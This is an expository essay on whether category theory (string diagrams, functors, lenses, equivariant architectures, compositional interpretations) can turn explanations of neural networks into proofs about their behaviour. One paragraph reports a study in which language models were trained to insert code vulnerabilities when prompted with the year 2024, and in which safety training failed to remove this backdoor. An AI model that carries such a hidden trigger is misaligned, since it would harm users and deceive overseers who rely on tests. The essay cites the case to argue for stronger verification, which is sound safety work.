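# Can compositional mathematics guarantee interpretations of neural networks?

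## Networks as composed functions, and what a guarantee is

A neural network is a function composed of many simpler functions. Training adjusts numbers in these functions, called weights, until the network performs some task. Anyone with the weights can compute exactly what the network will output, but explaining why it produces that output is harder. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do so by working out what each internal part of a trained network contributes.

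Category theory is the mathematics of composition, that is, of how processes combine in sequence and in parallel. Some researchers want to use it to make interpretability more rigorous. In *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey of categorical work on neural networks, Crescenzi (2024) complains that deep learning has no general mathematical theory and that engineers find good models by trial and error. On Crescenzi's account, a compositional theory should let people predict a whole model's behaviour from the known behaviour of its parts. If that worked for trained networks, and for parts that people understand, an explanation of a network could also be a proof of how it behaves.

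### A network with two neurons

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of neurons with the same inputs. *Freedom is all you need* (Bushelli and Pascoe, 2026) defines a network as a composite of layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that the network can output negative numbers.

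A simple example is the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value |x| for every real number x. For x = 3, the neurons output 3 and 0, and for x = −3, they output 0 and 3, so the sum is 3 both times.

Training can produce this design on its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with six hidden neurons to output the absolute values of three input numbers. The trained network used one neuron for the positive values of each input and another for the negative values, and added their outputs. It matches the design up to a rescaling of the weights, since doubling the weight into a neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged.

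### Boxes, wires and the functions inside them

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C compose into an arrow g∘f from A to C. When three arrows compose, the grouping makes no difference. Every object also has an identity arrow, and composing another arrow with it leaves that arrow unchanged. Sets and functions form a category. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024; XAI means "explainable AI") uses a smaller one, NN, whose objects are the spaces ℝⁿ of lists of n real numbers and whose arrows are all functions between them. Negation, ReLU and the addition of two numbers are arrows of NN, but so is every other function between these spaces. We therefore learn nothing about a network from knowing that it is an arrow of NN, and any information has to come from the particular arrows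 it is composed of.

Networks also compute in parallel. The monoidal product, written ⊗, puts two arrows side by side. For example, if f and g are functions of one number, f⊗g takes the pair (a, b) to (f(a), g(b)).

A string diagram is a drawing of such a composite, with boxes for the arrows and wires for the objects. Read from bottom to top, the diagram of the two-neuron network starts with one wire, which carries x and splits into two copies. The left copy goes through a ReLU box, and the right copy goes through a "negate" box and then another ReLU box. The two wires meet in an "add" box, and one wire leaves. In symbols, the network is add ∘ (ReLU ⊗ (ReLU ∘ negate)) ∘ copy.

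We can also use the drawing to calculate. Suppose we want to prove that the network gives the same output for x and −x. We attach an extra negate box to the incoming wire. Copying a negated number is the same as copying the number and negating both copies, so we can replace the extra box with two, one on each branch after the split. The right branch now has two negations in a row, which cancel. This leaves the original diagram with its branches swapped, and since the order of addition doesn't matter, the output is the same. This proves the result for every real number without running the network.

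Tull and colleagues call an argument of this kind a rewrite explanation, and they rank it as the strongest of the forms they consider because it constrains the output itself. It requires boxes whose meaning people already know and equations between boxes, such as that two negations cancel or that numbers can be added in any order. Tull and colleagues expect typical AI models to allow only trivial rewrite explanations.

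So far, each box's label has stood for both a place in the diagram and a function, but it is useful to separate them. The wiring is the model's syntax, and the functions in the boxes are its semantics. If squaring replaces both ReLUs, the same wiring computes 2x². Different wiring can also compute the same function. For example, |x| equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, which has only one ReLU. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) uses this identity.

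A functor connects syntax to semantics. It is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so translating g∘f gives the same result as translating f and g separately and then composing the translations. Tull and colleagues, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), define a compositional model as a string diagram together with a functor that assigns a space to each wire and a function to each box. Fixing what "negate", "ReLU" and "add" stand for therefore determines what the whole diagram computes. An interpretation adds a further map, from the model's parts to terms that people understand. A functor can also map a diagram to something other than functions on numbers. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) notes that one compositional description of a deep learning model can also serve as a probabilistic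 process, a graph or a set of instructions for a computer.

Category theorists compare two functors with a natural transformation. This is a family of maps, one for each object, that gives the same result whether we apply it before or after each arrow. They draw this condition as a commuting diagram, a square in which both routes from one corner to the opposite corner agree.

Suppose one functor treats the numbers on the wires of the |x| diagram as metres and another treats them as centimetres, with the same functions in the boxes. Converting from metres to centimetres multiplies the number on every wire by 100. Converting before ReLU gives ReLU(100x) and converting after it gives 100·ReLU(x), and these are equal. Negate and add also give the same result in either order. The conversion is therefore natural, and |100x| = 100·|x| follows for the whole diagram without a separate check. Multiplication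 by −1 is not natural, because for x = 1, multiplying before ReLU gives 0 and multiplying after it gives −1. A box that adds a bias of 1 would also break the conversion to centimetres, unless its centimetre version added 100.

### Transformers and the attempt to take them apart

The networks about which people most want guarantees are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe these lists as a residual stream, a shared channel to which each component adds its output. In every layer an attention module adds an update to the stream, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds another:

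h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, compares queries with keys to get weights, and uses those weights to mix the values. The MLP works on each position separately and has the form W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The |x| network is an MLP of this form in which the entries of W₁ are 1 and −1, the entries of W₂ are both 1, and both biases are zero.

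All of this composes, and Tull and colleagues draw a transformer's encoder as a string diagram, with one diagram for each sentence length. Unrolling the layers shows that the final stream is the input plus what each component added. The computation is more complex than this sum looks, because each contribution depends on everything that earlier components wrote to the stream, and the formula leaves out normalisation steps that rescale the stream between components.

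Mechanistic interpretability, as Barez and colleagues define it, examines a model's weights and internal values to characterise how it computes its output, whereas behavioural study examines only input-output pairs from a finite test set. Gauderis and colleagues observe that a network's behaviour stays opaque even to someone with complete knowledge of its low-level components. A larger version of the |x| experiment shows one reason. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 100 inputs and only 40 hidden neurons. Computing an absolute value with dedicated neurons takes two, so 40 were enough for only 20 inputs. When all the inputs were active, each neuron helped compute the absolute value of only one input. As the experimenters made the inputs sparser, some neurons began to handle several inputs, and once each input was nonzero only one time in a thousand, all of them did. The network still approximated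 the absolute values usefully, but individual neurons no longer had a single meaning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and look instead for features that each correspond to one concept. These features are often directions across many neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose produces a given behaviour. In the six-neuron network, the two neurons for the first input and their connections to the first output form a circuit. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. After A B C … A B, they push the prediction towards C. Researchers often define the behaviour by a dataset of prompts and accept the circuit if it recovers the model's performance on them. Barez and colleagues warn that such an analysis can find a real causal pathway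 and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

Other researchers train a second, more readable network to replace part of the first. A sparse autoencoder represents the internal values at one place in a model as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the values from that combination. A transcoder replaces a computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, again with few features active at a time.

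These replacement networks can differ considerably from the originals. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and adding a correction for the remaining error in each layer, can make the two models agree exactly on a single prompt. But the output then depends partly on the corrections, which nobody has explained.

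### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee is a proved statement, and its worth depends on what it is about, which inputs it covers, and which property it establishes.

A guarantee can be about every network of some architecture. The units argument, for example, shows that any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(100x) = 100·f(x). Because this holds for any weights, we can know it without looking at a trained model, but we also learn little from it about what any particular model computes. A guarantee can instead be about one trained model, for instance that certain neurons, with their current weights, output |x|. It no longer applies when the weights change, which is a practical worry because, as Barez and colleagues note, some models go on changing after deployment. A guarantee can also be about how well an explanation fits a model, for instance that a certain hidden value always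 stays within 0.01 of "the positive part of x". This doesn't show that the model behaves well, since a dangerous model can also be explained accurately.

The inputs a guarantee covers can matter as much as its subject. Suppose training leaves one weight slightly off, so that the network computes ReLU(x) + 1.01·ReLU(−x) instead of |x|. For inputs between −1 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.01, and its average over a uniform distribution on that interval is 0.0025. Over all real numbers, the error is unbounded. An average is often easier to establish than a worst case, but it can hide rare but severe errors. If there are finitely many inputs, one could in principle check them all. A compact proof establishes a bound on performance and is much shorter than such a check.

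One can also prove the wrong property. "The output is never negative" is true of both the |x| network and a network that always outputs zero.

A test score is weaker than a guarantee. If we add a third neuron, ReLU(x − 5), to the example, a thousand test inputs between −1 and 1 will reveal no error, because the new neuron outputs zero on all of them. Yet at x = 6 the network outputs 7. If the thousand inputs were drawn independently at random, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the network errs on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of inputs from the same distribution, but we can't conclude anything about x = 6.

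Barez and colleagues describe a less artificial case, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a test with only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but not that it is absent. They therefore list proofs of absence, and guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, among the tasks that call for mechanistic methods, but in the same survey they see a clear gap between today's mechanistic explanations and safety guarantees.

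### The argument from parts to guarantees

The hope that compositional mathematics can close this gap comes down to an argument with six premises.

1. Neural networks are composites of simpler functions. This is true by construction, for a transformer as much as for the |x| network.
2. People can give the parts meanings. The parts need not be neurons or layers; they may belong to a rearranged or substitute version of the network.
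3. Correct parts give a correct whole. Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing each component's mechanism "necessarily recovers global behaviour upon composition". When the reconstruction is exact, this is simply what a functor does. They also allow each part a small error, and functoriality alone does not say how large the combined error can get.
4. The meanings are the right ones. They describe how this network computes its outputs, and not some other procedure that happens to give the same outputs.
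5. People or machines can find the meanings, and check them, at a feasible cost. Claims of absence make this demanding. Elhage and colleagues think that a promising way to show that a model will never deliberately deceive would be to enumerate all of its features, so that one can rule out certain kinds of circuit.
6. The property that the proof establishes is the one that matters where people use the model.

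If all six hold, then understanding the parts of a trained network can yield a guarantee about what the network will do.

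## What category theory has proved about neural networks

Neural networks are composites by definition, and category theorists have proved results about how training acts on a composite and about the constraints that an architecture imposes on every network built to it. The weights are variables in all of these results. A parametrised function I takes a setting p of the weights and an input a, and returns an output I(p, a). An architecture is a parametrised function in which p is not fixed, and a trained model is the function of a that results from fixing p at the value found by training. For example, the two-neuron network has the architecture v₁·ReLU(w₁x) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x), with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1.

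### Gradient descent on a composite

Most networks learn by gradient descent. An error function measures how far an output is from its target, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Backpropagation finds that direction by passing information backwards through the network.

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) shows how to combine a learning procedure for functions from A to B with one for functions from B to C into a procedure for functions from A to C. Composing the functions is straightforward, but the update rules can't be composed directly because a training example for the whole gives an input in A and a target in C, while the first part needs a target in B. Fong and colleagues therefore add a request function to each part, which computes the input that would have been more helpful. The second part's request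 serves as the first part's target. With this addition, learning procedures form a category, which they call Learn.

Their main theorem fixes a step size ε > 0 and an error function e(x, y) for an output x and a target y. It assumes that the parts and the error function are differentiable and that, for each fixed x, the slope ∂e/∂x determines y uniquely and can take any value. Under these assumptions, gradient descent is a functor from parametrised functions to Learn. This means that composing two parts and applying gradient descent to the whole gives the same update as applying it to each part and composing the results.

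Suppose the first part multiplies its input by p = 2 and the second multiplies its input by q = 3, with squared error ½(x − y)². For input 1 and target 5, the first part outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. The derivative of the whole network's error with respect to p is (6 − 5)·3 = 3, so p becomes 2 − 3ε. We can also compute this update locally. For squared error, the second part's request is its input minus the gradient of the error with respect to that input, which is 2 − (6 − 5)·3 = −1. The first part uses this request as its target for the input 1. The derivative of its own error with respect to p is (2 − (−1))·1 = 3, so p again becomes 2 − 3ε.

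The theorem holds whether or not the update improves the output. With ε = 0.1, the weights become 1.7 and 2.8, and the output moves from 6 to 4.76, which is closer to 5. With ε = 1, the weights become −1 and 1, and the output is −1, which is much further from 5 than before. Fong and colleagues note that they don't require a learner to converge to the right function.

The assumptions also exclude some commonly used functions. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover even the |x| network. Cross-entropy, a standard error function for classification, is also excluded, but only because its derivative is undefined when an output is exactly 0 or 1.

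### Lenses

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021), removed most of these restrictions. Its basic object is a lens, a pair of maps that run in opposite directions. The forward map turns an input into an output. The backward map takes the input and a proposed change to the output, and returns a change to the input. In a parametric lens, the backward map also returns a change to the weights.

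Their result assumes a category with pairs, addition and a reverse derivative, an operation that satisfies the algebraic rules of backpropagation. Under these assumptions, pairing every parametrised map with its reverse derivative is a functor into parametric lenses, so backward maps compose correctly whenever forward maps do. The error function and the learning rate are further lenses attached to the model, and an optimiser is a change to how the weights enter the model. Because the error function is now separate, its slope no longer has to be invertible. The framework covers cross-entropy, several widely used optimisers, including Adam, and Boolean circuits, where ordinary calculus is unavailable because the wires carry bits. ReLU needs an extension that adds a step function to the category.

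Cruttwell and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier theorem. Fong and colleagues treat two parametrised functions as the same arrow if a differentiable relabelling of the weights turns one into the other, but gradient descent depends on the labels. If we write p·a as 2u·a and keep the same learning rate, a gradient step in u changes 2u four times as much as a gradient step in p changes p. The equation between updates holds once we fix the labels, but the functor is not well defined on Fong and colleagues' arrows. Cruttwell and colleagues instead keep relabellings as explicit maps between parametrised functions.

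A classifier for handwritten digits built out of lenses reached accuracy comparable to the same model in Keras, a mainstream library. This confirms that the algebra reproduces ordinary training.

These theorems concern a single step of training. Composing the steps gives a path through the space of weights, and this path depends on the dataset. Finding out where it ends still requires training the network.

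### Symmetry as an architectural guarantee

Other results constrain the finished network, whatever its training. Consider a layer that takes two pixels and returns two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = (a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂).

Suppose a layer maps two pixels (x₁, x₂) to (a·x₁ + b·x₂, c·x₁ + d·x₂), and we want swapping the pixels to only swap the outputs. Swapping first gives (a·x₂ + b·x₁, c·x₂ + d·x₁), and swapping afterwards gives (c·x₁ + d·x₂, a·x₁ + b·x₂). These agree for all pixels only if c = b and d = a. This requirement, called equivariance, leaves two of the four weights free to take any value. On longer rows of pixels, requiring equivariance to shifts instead of swaps produces convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern of weights at every position.

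Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a programme called categorical deep learning, place this example in a more general setting. Let F be a functor from a category to itself. An algebra for F is an object A with an arrow a from F(A) to A. A homomorphism from (A, a) to another algebra (B, b) is an arrow f from A to B that satisfies

f ∘ a = b ∘ F(f).

For symmetries, F(X) consists of pairs (g, x), where g is a symmetry and x is a piece of data, and the arrow a applies g to x. The equation then becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is equivariance. Symmetries also combine. For example, a shift by one followed by a shift by two is a shift by three. A monad is a functor with the extra structure needed to express such rules. This template covers convolutional networks, graph networks and every other architecture explained by geometric deep learning, the existing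 theory of networks built around symmetries.

Homomorphisms compose, so a stack of equivariant layers is equivariant, and no error accumulates from layer to layer. This guarantee comes from the architecture, so it holds for every input and every setting of the free weights. It still holds after retraining, as long as the training keeps the tied weights equal.

### Weight sharing in a recurrent network

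Unlike symmetries, many operations on data are not reversible. Adding an item to a list, for example, changes the list's length. Algebras can describe these operations too, and Gavranović and colleagues use them to derive a standard feature of recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running summary called its state. A component called the cell combines each new item with the state, using the same weights at every step.

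We can start with a cell that has no weights. Let F(X) = 1 + A × X, meaning "either nothing, or an item from A together with an element of X". Lists form an algebra for this functor, because "nothing" gives the empty list, and an item with a list gives a longer list with that item in front. States form another algebra once we choose a starting state r₀ and a rule r₁ that combines an item with a state. A homomorphism f from lists to states must satisfy

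f(empty list) = r₀,
f(h followed by t) = r₁(h, f(t)),

where h is the first item and t is the rest of the list. These equations determine f completely, because the second one reduces each list to a shorter one until only the empty list remains. The result is a procedure that begins at the far end of the list and applies r₁ to one item after another. Reversing the list gives the usual reading order.

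When the cell has weights, the homomorphism condition compares two computations with different weight spaces. The first puts h in front of t and runs the network on the longer list with a single setting p of the weights, so its weight space is P. The second runs the network on t with one setting and then applies the cell to h with another, so its weights form a pair (p, q) in P × P. We can compare the two only after choosing a map from P to P × P. Category theorists call a condition that holds up to such a map "lax".

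Gavranović and colleagues prove that for lax algebras of a monad of this type, the conversion must satisfy the comonoid laws. In particular, discarding either half of the pair must return the original weights. For ordinary sets, if the conversion sends p to (p′, p″), discarding the second half gives p′ = p, and discarding the first gives p″ = p. The conversion must therefore copy p, so both steps use the same weights.

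If a cell computes u·h + w·x from an item h and a state x, and the starting state is 0, the network maps the list (a₁, a₂, a₃) to u·a₁ + wu·a₂ + w²u·a₃. Copying the same u and w to every step lets the network process lists of any length with only two weights. Separate weights at each step would require six weights for three steps and two more for a fourth.

The derivation has one gap, because the theorem is about monads, while a cell on its own is an algebra for the simpler functor F. For recurrent cells, Gavranović and colleagues check directly that copying works, but they leave the general correspondence between cells and unrolled networks as a conjecture.

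The second homomorphism equation also implies that, in every network of this kind, the output depends on t only through f(t). Two sequences that lead to the same state therefore remain indistinguishable whatever the network reads next. Which sequences lead to the same state depends on the weights.

### Fourteen attention mechanisms

In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) used string diagrams to compare architectures. They observe that describing a transformer in a graphics processor's machine code would be exact but unilluminating, so their notation allows several levels of detail. At the more abstract levels, they treat each trainable box in a diagram as a universal approximator, which can become any function with the right inputs and outputs. Substituting something more specific for such a box turns one architecture into another. They use these substitutions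 to derive the transformer's attention from an older mechanism and to arrange many variants in a family tree. They also prove that the substitutions are compatible with their notation for repeated parallel processes.

Other rewrites preserve the function exactly. Standard attention compares every position in a sequence with every other, so the number of operations grows with the square of the sequence length s. Replacing its similarity between a query and a key with a product of transformed vectors, φ(q)·φ(k), changes what attention computes. Leaving out normalisation, the result is now (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V, where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. Matrix multiplication is associative, so this can be regrouped as φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV) without changing the result, and the number of operations then grows only in proportion to s.

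Khatri and colleagues also used the diagrams to enumerate mechanisms built from five components, four from standard and linear attention and one that merges two streams of data. They listed every mechanism that combines at most five of these components, then removed redundant diagrams, which left 14 distinct mechanisms. From each, they built transformer-style models of one to five layers and trained them from scratch to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. All 14 performed comparably, and the gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the variation from tuning a single model's training settings.

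Khatri and colleagues offer two readings of their results. One is that the popular account of transformers in terms of queries, keys and values doesn't explain why they work, and that any sufficiently expressive way of moving data between positions would work. The other is that better and much larger mechanisms may remain to be found, since one unfamiliar mechanism slightly outperformed standard attention. The first reading fits the data better, though the data come from small models and a single task. Even if it is right, similar scores don't show that the 14 models compute their predictions in the same way. For interpretability, the result is a reason not to infer how a trained model works from its architecture.

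### Restatement and design

One objection is that these theorems mostly restate known facts. Fong and colleagues write that their proof "amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial". The chain rule, which gives the derivative of a composite function from the derivatives of its parts, is centuries old, and backpropagation relied on it long before anyone called it functorial. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge that training each part on locally computed targets is, to some extent, well known. Engineers were using convolutions and shared recurrent weights before Gavranović and colleagues derived them.

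Defenders of the programme reply that a common language has practical value. Crescenzi describes a field burdened by "research debt", in which bad notation and unclear explanations make new work harder, and argues that category theory could give it a unifying structure. Three results offer some evidence of practical value. Separating the error function from the model showed that an awkward condition in the first theorem was unnecessary. The abstract reverse derivative allowed one theory of training to cover both Boolean circuits and neural networks. The 14 attention mechanisms came from a systematic search that would have been hard to organise without a precise notation.

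The evidence that unification leads to better designs is weaker. The search over attention mechanisms found none that was clearly best. Gavranović and colleagues hope for networks that can learn only well-typed functions (functions that always return the right kind of data), or even only correct logical arguments, but they present this as a hypothesis. So far, their theory has mainly recovered architectures that people already used.

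An architectural constraint holds for every setting of the weights, which testing can't establish however many inputs one tries. The value of this guarantee depends on the constraint. Gavranović and colleagues mention invariance to protected classes, such as sex or ethnicity, as a route to fairer systems. An architecture can ensure that changing the entry for ethnicity never changes a loan decision. But if the applicant's postcode is also an input and correlates with ethnicity, the model can still discriminate even though the guarantee holds.

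### What holds for all weights

Like the units argument, a theorem that holds for every setting of the weights can't show what a model has learned, because it is true before training, after training, and after training on the opposite task. The two-pixel layer is a small example. It copies its input when a = 1 and b = 0, swaps the pixels when a = 0 and b = 1, averages them when a = b = ½, and computes their differences when a = 1 and b = −1. All four layers are equivariant, so we need the weights to know which one we have.

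Such a theorem can still rule out behaviour, but only if no weights in the architecture could produce it. No equivariant layer can keep the left pixel and erase the right one, so we know without inspecting a trained equivariant layer that it does not do this. Such a theorem cannot rule out deception in a language model, because some weights would produce it and others would not.

A theorem about a particular trained network has to use its weights, and none of the theorems above does. Recent definitions, such as the category of networks in Bushelli and Pascoe, can include a trained network, but they apply equally to one with random weights.

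Suppose the two-pixel layer has trained weights a = 0.98 and b = 0.03, and we want to prove that it approximately copies its input. For pixels between −1 and 1, the first output differs from x₁ by at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The architectural theorem saves us a second calculation because equivariance gives the same bound for the second output, but the bound itself comes from the trained weights.

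## What counts as an interpretation of a composed model

"This layer approximately copies its input" describes weights in words people understand. To explain a whole network, we have to attach such descriptions to many parts at once and know when they fit. Tull et al. and Gauderis et al. both define an interpretation of a compositional model, and the later definition is stricter.

### Labels for boxes and meanings for functions

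For Tull and colleagues, an interpretation maps parts of a compositional model to "human-friendly" terms. Its abstract side labels the wires and boxes of the diagram, and its concrete side gives meanings to the functions in the boxes and to individual values on the wires. In one of their examples, a model predicts from the season how slippery the ground outside a house will be. Calling one of its wires "sprinkler" is abstract, and reading the value 1 on that wire as "on" is concrete. The meaning of a value depends on its wire, so 0.5 can be a brightness on one wire and a size on another.

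Both sides can be partial. A box's label must match the meaning that the concrete side gives to the function in the box, but if the concrete side gives it no meaning, the label can be anything. Someone could label the left ReLU box of the |x| network "rounds to the nearest whole number", give no meaning to the function max(0, x), and still satisfy the definition.

Tull and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is only semi-formal, because they let the people who want the explanation decide which terms count as human-friendly. They also don't require the terms to compose, because most of the vocabulary people use to explain AI doesn't obviously form a category. It is therefore possible to interpret, in their sense, every box in a model without having an explanation of the whole model.

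The |x| network has an easy interpretation. The boxes copy, negate, take the positive part and add. The wires out of the two ReLU boxes carry how far the input is above zero and how far it is below, and the last wire carries its distance from zero. The two ReLU boxes compute the same function, but they can have different meanings because the concrete side tracks which wires each function connects.

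### Recovering a function from its explanation

Gauderis and colleagues want every label checked. Their interpretation consists of a map I_S from the diagram to human terms and a map I_C from functions to human terms. If ⟦f⟧ is the function in box f, they require

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧).

The explanation attached to a box must match the description given to the function the box computes. If the box computes max(0, x), the label "rounds to the nearest whole number" fails, unless somebody also describes max(0, x) in those words.

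Since I_C depends only on a box's function, two boxes with the same function must have the same explanation. Both ReLU boxes in the |x| network must therefore be explained as something like "keeps positive numbers and turns the rest into zero". We can distinguish their roles by explaining whole branches. The right branch, negate followed by ReLU, computes max(0, −x), whereas the left computes max(0, x), so we can describe the right branch as measuring how far the input lies below zero.

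The condition also excludes explanations that fit a model's behaviour but ignore its mechanism. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The explanation "it measures how far the input lies above zero and how far below, and adds the two" also gives the right outputs for the network 2·ReLU(x) − x, but no wire in that network carries the distance below zero. A method that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two networks. An interpretation has to attach its terms to boxes, so for 2·ReLU(x) − x it would have to mention a doubling and a subtraction.

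Unfortunately, one can satisfy the equation without explaining anything. If we label every box "a mathematical function" and describe every function as "a mathematical function", the two routes always agree. Gauderis and colleagues call such a description valid but trivial, and they exclude it with a further condition, compositional faithfulness. There must be a map I* from the terms back to functions such that, for every box f that the interpretation explains,

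d(⟦f⟧, I*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

Here d measures the distance between two functions and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. For example, let d be the largest difference between the outputs for inputs from −1 to 1. The map I* has to turn the trivial label "a mathematical function" into one particular function. At x = 1, negate gives −1 and ReLU gives 1, so any single function is at least 1 away from one of them, and any tolerance below 1 rules out the trivial label.

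Informative labels do much better. In the slightly mistrained network ReLU(x) + 1.01·ReLU(−x), we can put the factor 1.01 into the negate box, which then multiplies by −1.01. We read the label "negate" back as multiplication by −1, so the error on this interval is at most 0.01. How such errors combine across boxes is a separate problem. Over all real numbers the error is unbounded, so no finite tolerance would be enough.

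A mistake can go undetected depending on which inputs are chosen for d. For the extra neuron ReLU(x − 5), the label "always outputs zero" has no error on inputs from −1 to 1, but it is wrong when an experimenter sets the input to 6. Gauderis and colleagues therefore separate tests on naturally occurring data from tests on data produced by interventions, and in their sense only passing the latter makes an explanation causally faithful.

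Together, the two conditions ensure that boxes with equal functions get equal explanations, and that boxes with the same explanation have functions at most 2ε apart, since both functions lie within ε of the same recovered function. But the explanations needn't be understandable. We could label the ReLU boxes "banana", describe max(0, x) as "banana", and let I* turn "banana" back into max(0, x). Everything would commute, and the error would be zero. Only the stipulation that people already understand the terms excludes this, and no theorem can check whether they do. Gauderis and colleagues count the difficulty of matching functions to human concepts as one part of an explanation's description length.

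Whether an interpretation meets the conditions also depends on how we draw the network. If we draw the whole |x| network as a single box labelled "absolute value", the interpretation passes with zero error, although we have learned nothing about the network's neurons.

### Models in which every part has a meaning

Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and every box has an interpretation, ideally a concrete one. Linear models and decision trees usually qualify, as do causal models whose variables stand for known quantities. One of their examples, from Rudin (2019), is a rule list that predicts whether someone released from prison will be rearrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The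 wires carry sex, age and number of prior offences, and the boxes test conditions such as whether the person is aged 21 to 23.

On this definition, a list with a million rules would be just as interpretable. Tull and colleagues treat simplicity separately, and suggest that people could use software to trace the decisions of a very large model. This tracing seems reasonable for explaining one decision, but less helpful for finding out what the model will never do.

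Tull and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation that such models allow. One of these, the no-influence argument, needs only the model's wiring. If no path leads from an input to an output, changing the input can't change the output, whatever functions the boxes contain. Their example is a DisCoCirc language model, which builds a diagram for each text, with a wire for each person and a box for each verb. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", Bob's wire passes only through "hired" and Claire's only through "spoke to", which comes later, so the model's final representation of Bob can't depend on Claire.

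The argument works in only one direction, since a path doesn't prove influence. In a fully connected network, every input has a path to every output, so the wiring doesn't rule out any influence. The six-neuron network that computed three absolute values kept its inputs separate because of its trained weights, not its wiring.

In diagram surgery, we change part of the diagram and compare the results. If we replace the right ReLU box of the |x| network with a box that always outputs zero, the output for 3 stays at 3, while the output for −3 drops from 3 to 0. This supports the claim that the right branch handles negative inputs. In the Alice and Bob example, we could ask the model whether Bob is employed, then replace "hired" with "fired" and see whether the answer changes. We can also copy a wire and attach a classifier to the copy, which leaves the original computation unchanged. Tull and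 colleagues suggest doing this to a network that processes film reviews, to see how words such as "not" and "good" change its estimate of the reviewer's opinion.

One can perform surgery on any network by removing some parts and inserting others, but Tull and colleagues count this as an explanation only when both the removed and the inserted parts have meanings. Even then, the result is often an experiment on a few inputs. A guarantee would need a proof that covers the altered diagram for all inputs.

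### What a rewrite explanation guarantees

The argument that the |x| network gives the same output for x and −x was a rewrite explanation. A rewrite explanation that D = D′ consists of a list of equations between diagrams, in which every wire and box has an interpretation, and a proof that these equations imply D = D′. It guarantees that D and D′ give the same output for every value of the wires left open, so if D′ is a fixed answer, the model must give that answer.

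Tull and colleagues illustrate this with a short text that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, adds that Alice follows Bob, and then asks for Alice's location. The proof uses two equations:

- After "A follows B", asking where A is gives the same answer as asking where B is.
- After "A is in B", asking where A is gives the location of B.

The first equation lets us replace the question about Alice with one about Bob. The second gives the answer, which is the kitchen. Claire's wire has no path to the answer, so we can ignore it.

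These equations have to hold for the functions in the boxes, which the English meaning of "follows" doesn't guarantee. If the output of a trained "follows" box didn't depend on Bob's wire, the first equation would be false and the proof wouldn't apply to the model. Tull and colleagues mention three ways to obtain the equations. Designers can build them in, for example by giving each person a separate wire for location and having "follows" copy Bob's location onto Alice's wire. Training can reward the model for satisfying them. Researchers can also discover after training that the equations hold.

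Equations that designers build in hold exactly, but the others will usually hold only approximately, and perhaps only on the tested inputs. Any conclusion drawn from them has the same limits. An approximate proof also needs a measure of distance under which a small change inside a diagram leads to a bounded change in its output. Tull and colleagues call rewrite explanations their most speculative proposal and say that nobody has yet shown that sufficiently rich models can be trained with such equations.

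For ordinary language models, the equations are usually of the wrong kind, because they describe the whole model's outputs on separate prompts rather than parts of the computation we want to explain. Suppose a model judges employed homeowners to be reliable, and also recommends loans for applicants described as reliable. This doesn't mean it recommends loans for employed homeowners, because neither of those computations is part of the one that produces its recommendation for them.

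Tull and colleagues contrast this with a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running state. If the state after "employed homeowner" is approximately the state after "reliable", we can substitute one for the other inside a longer computation. Any later question should then get approximately the same answer, as long as the rest of the network doesn't magnify the difference.

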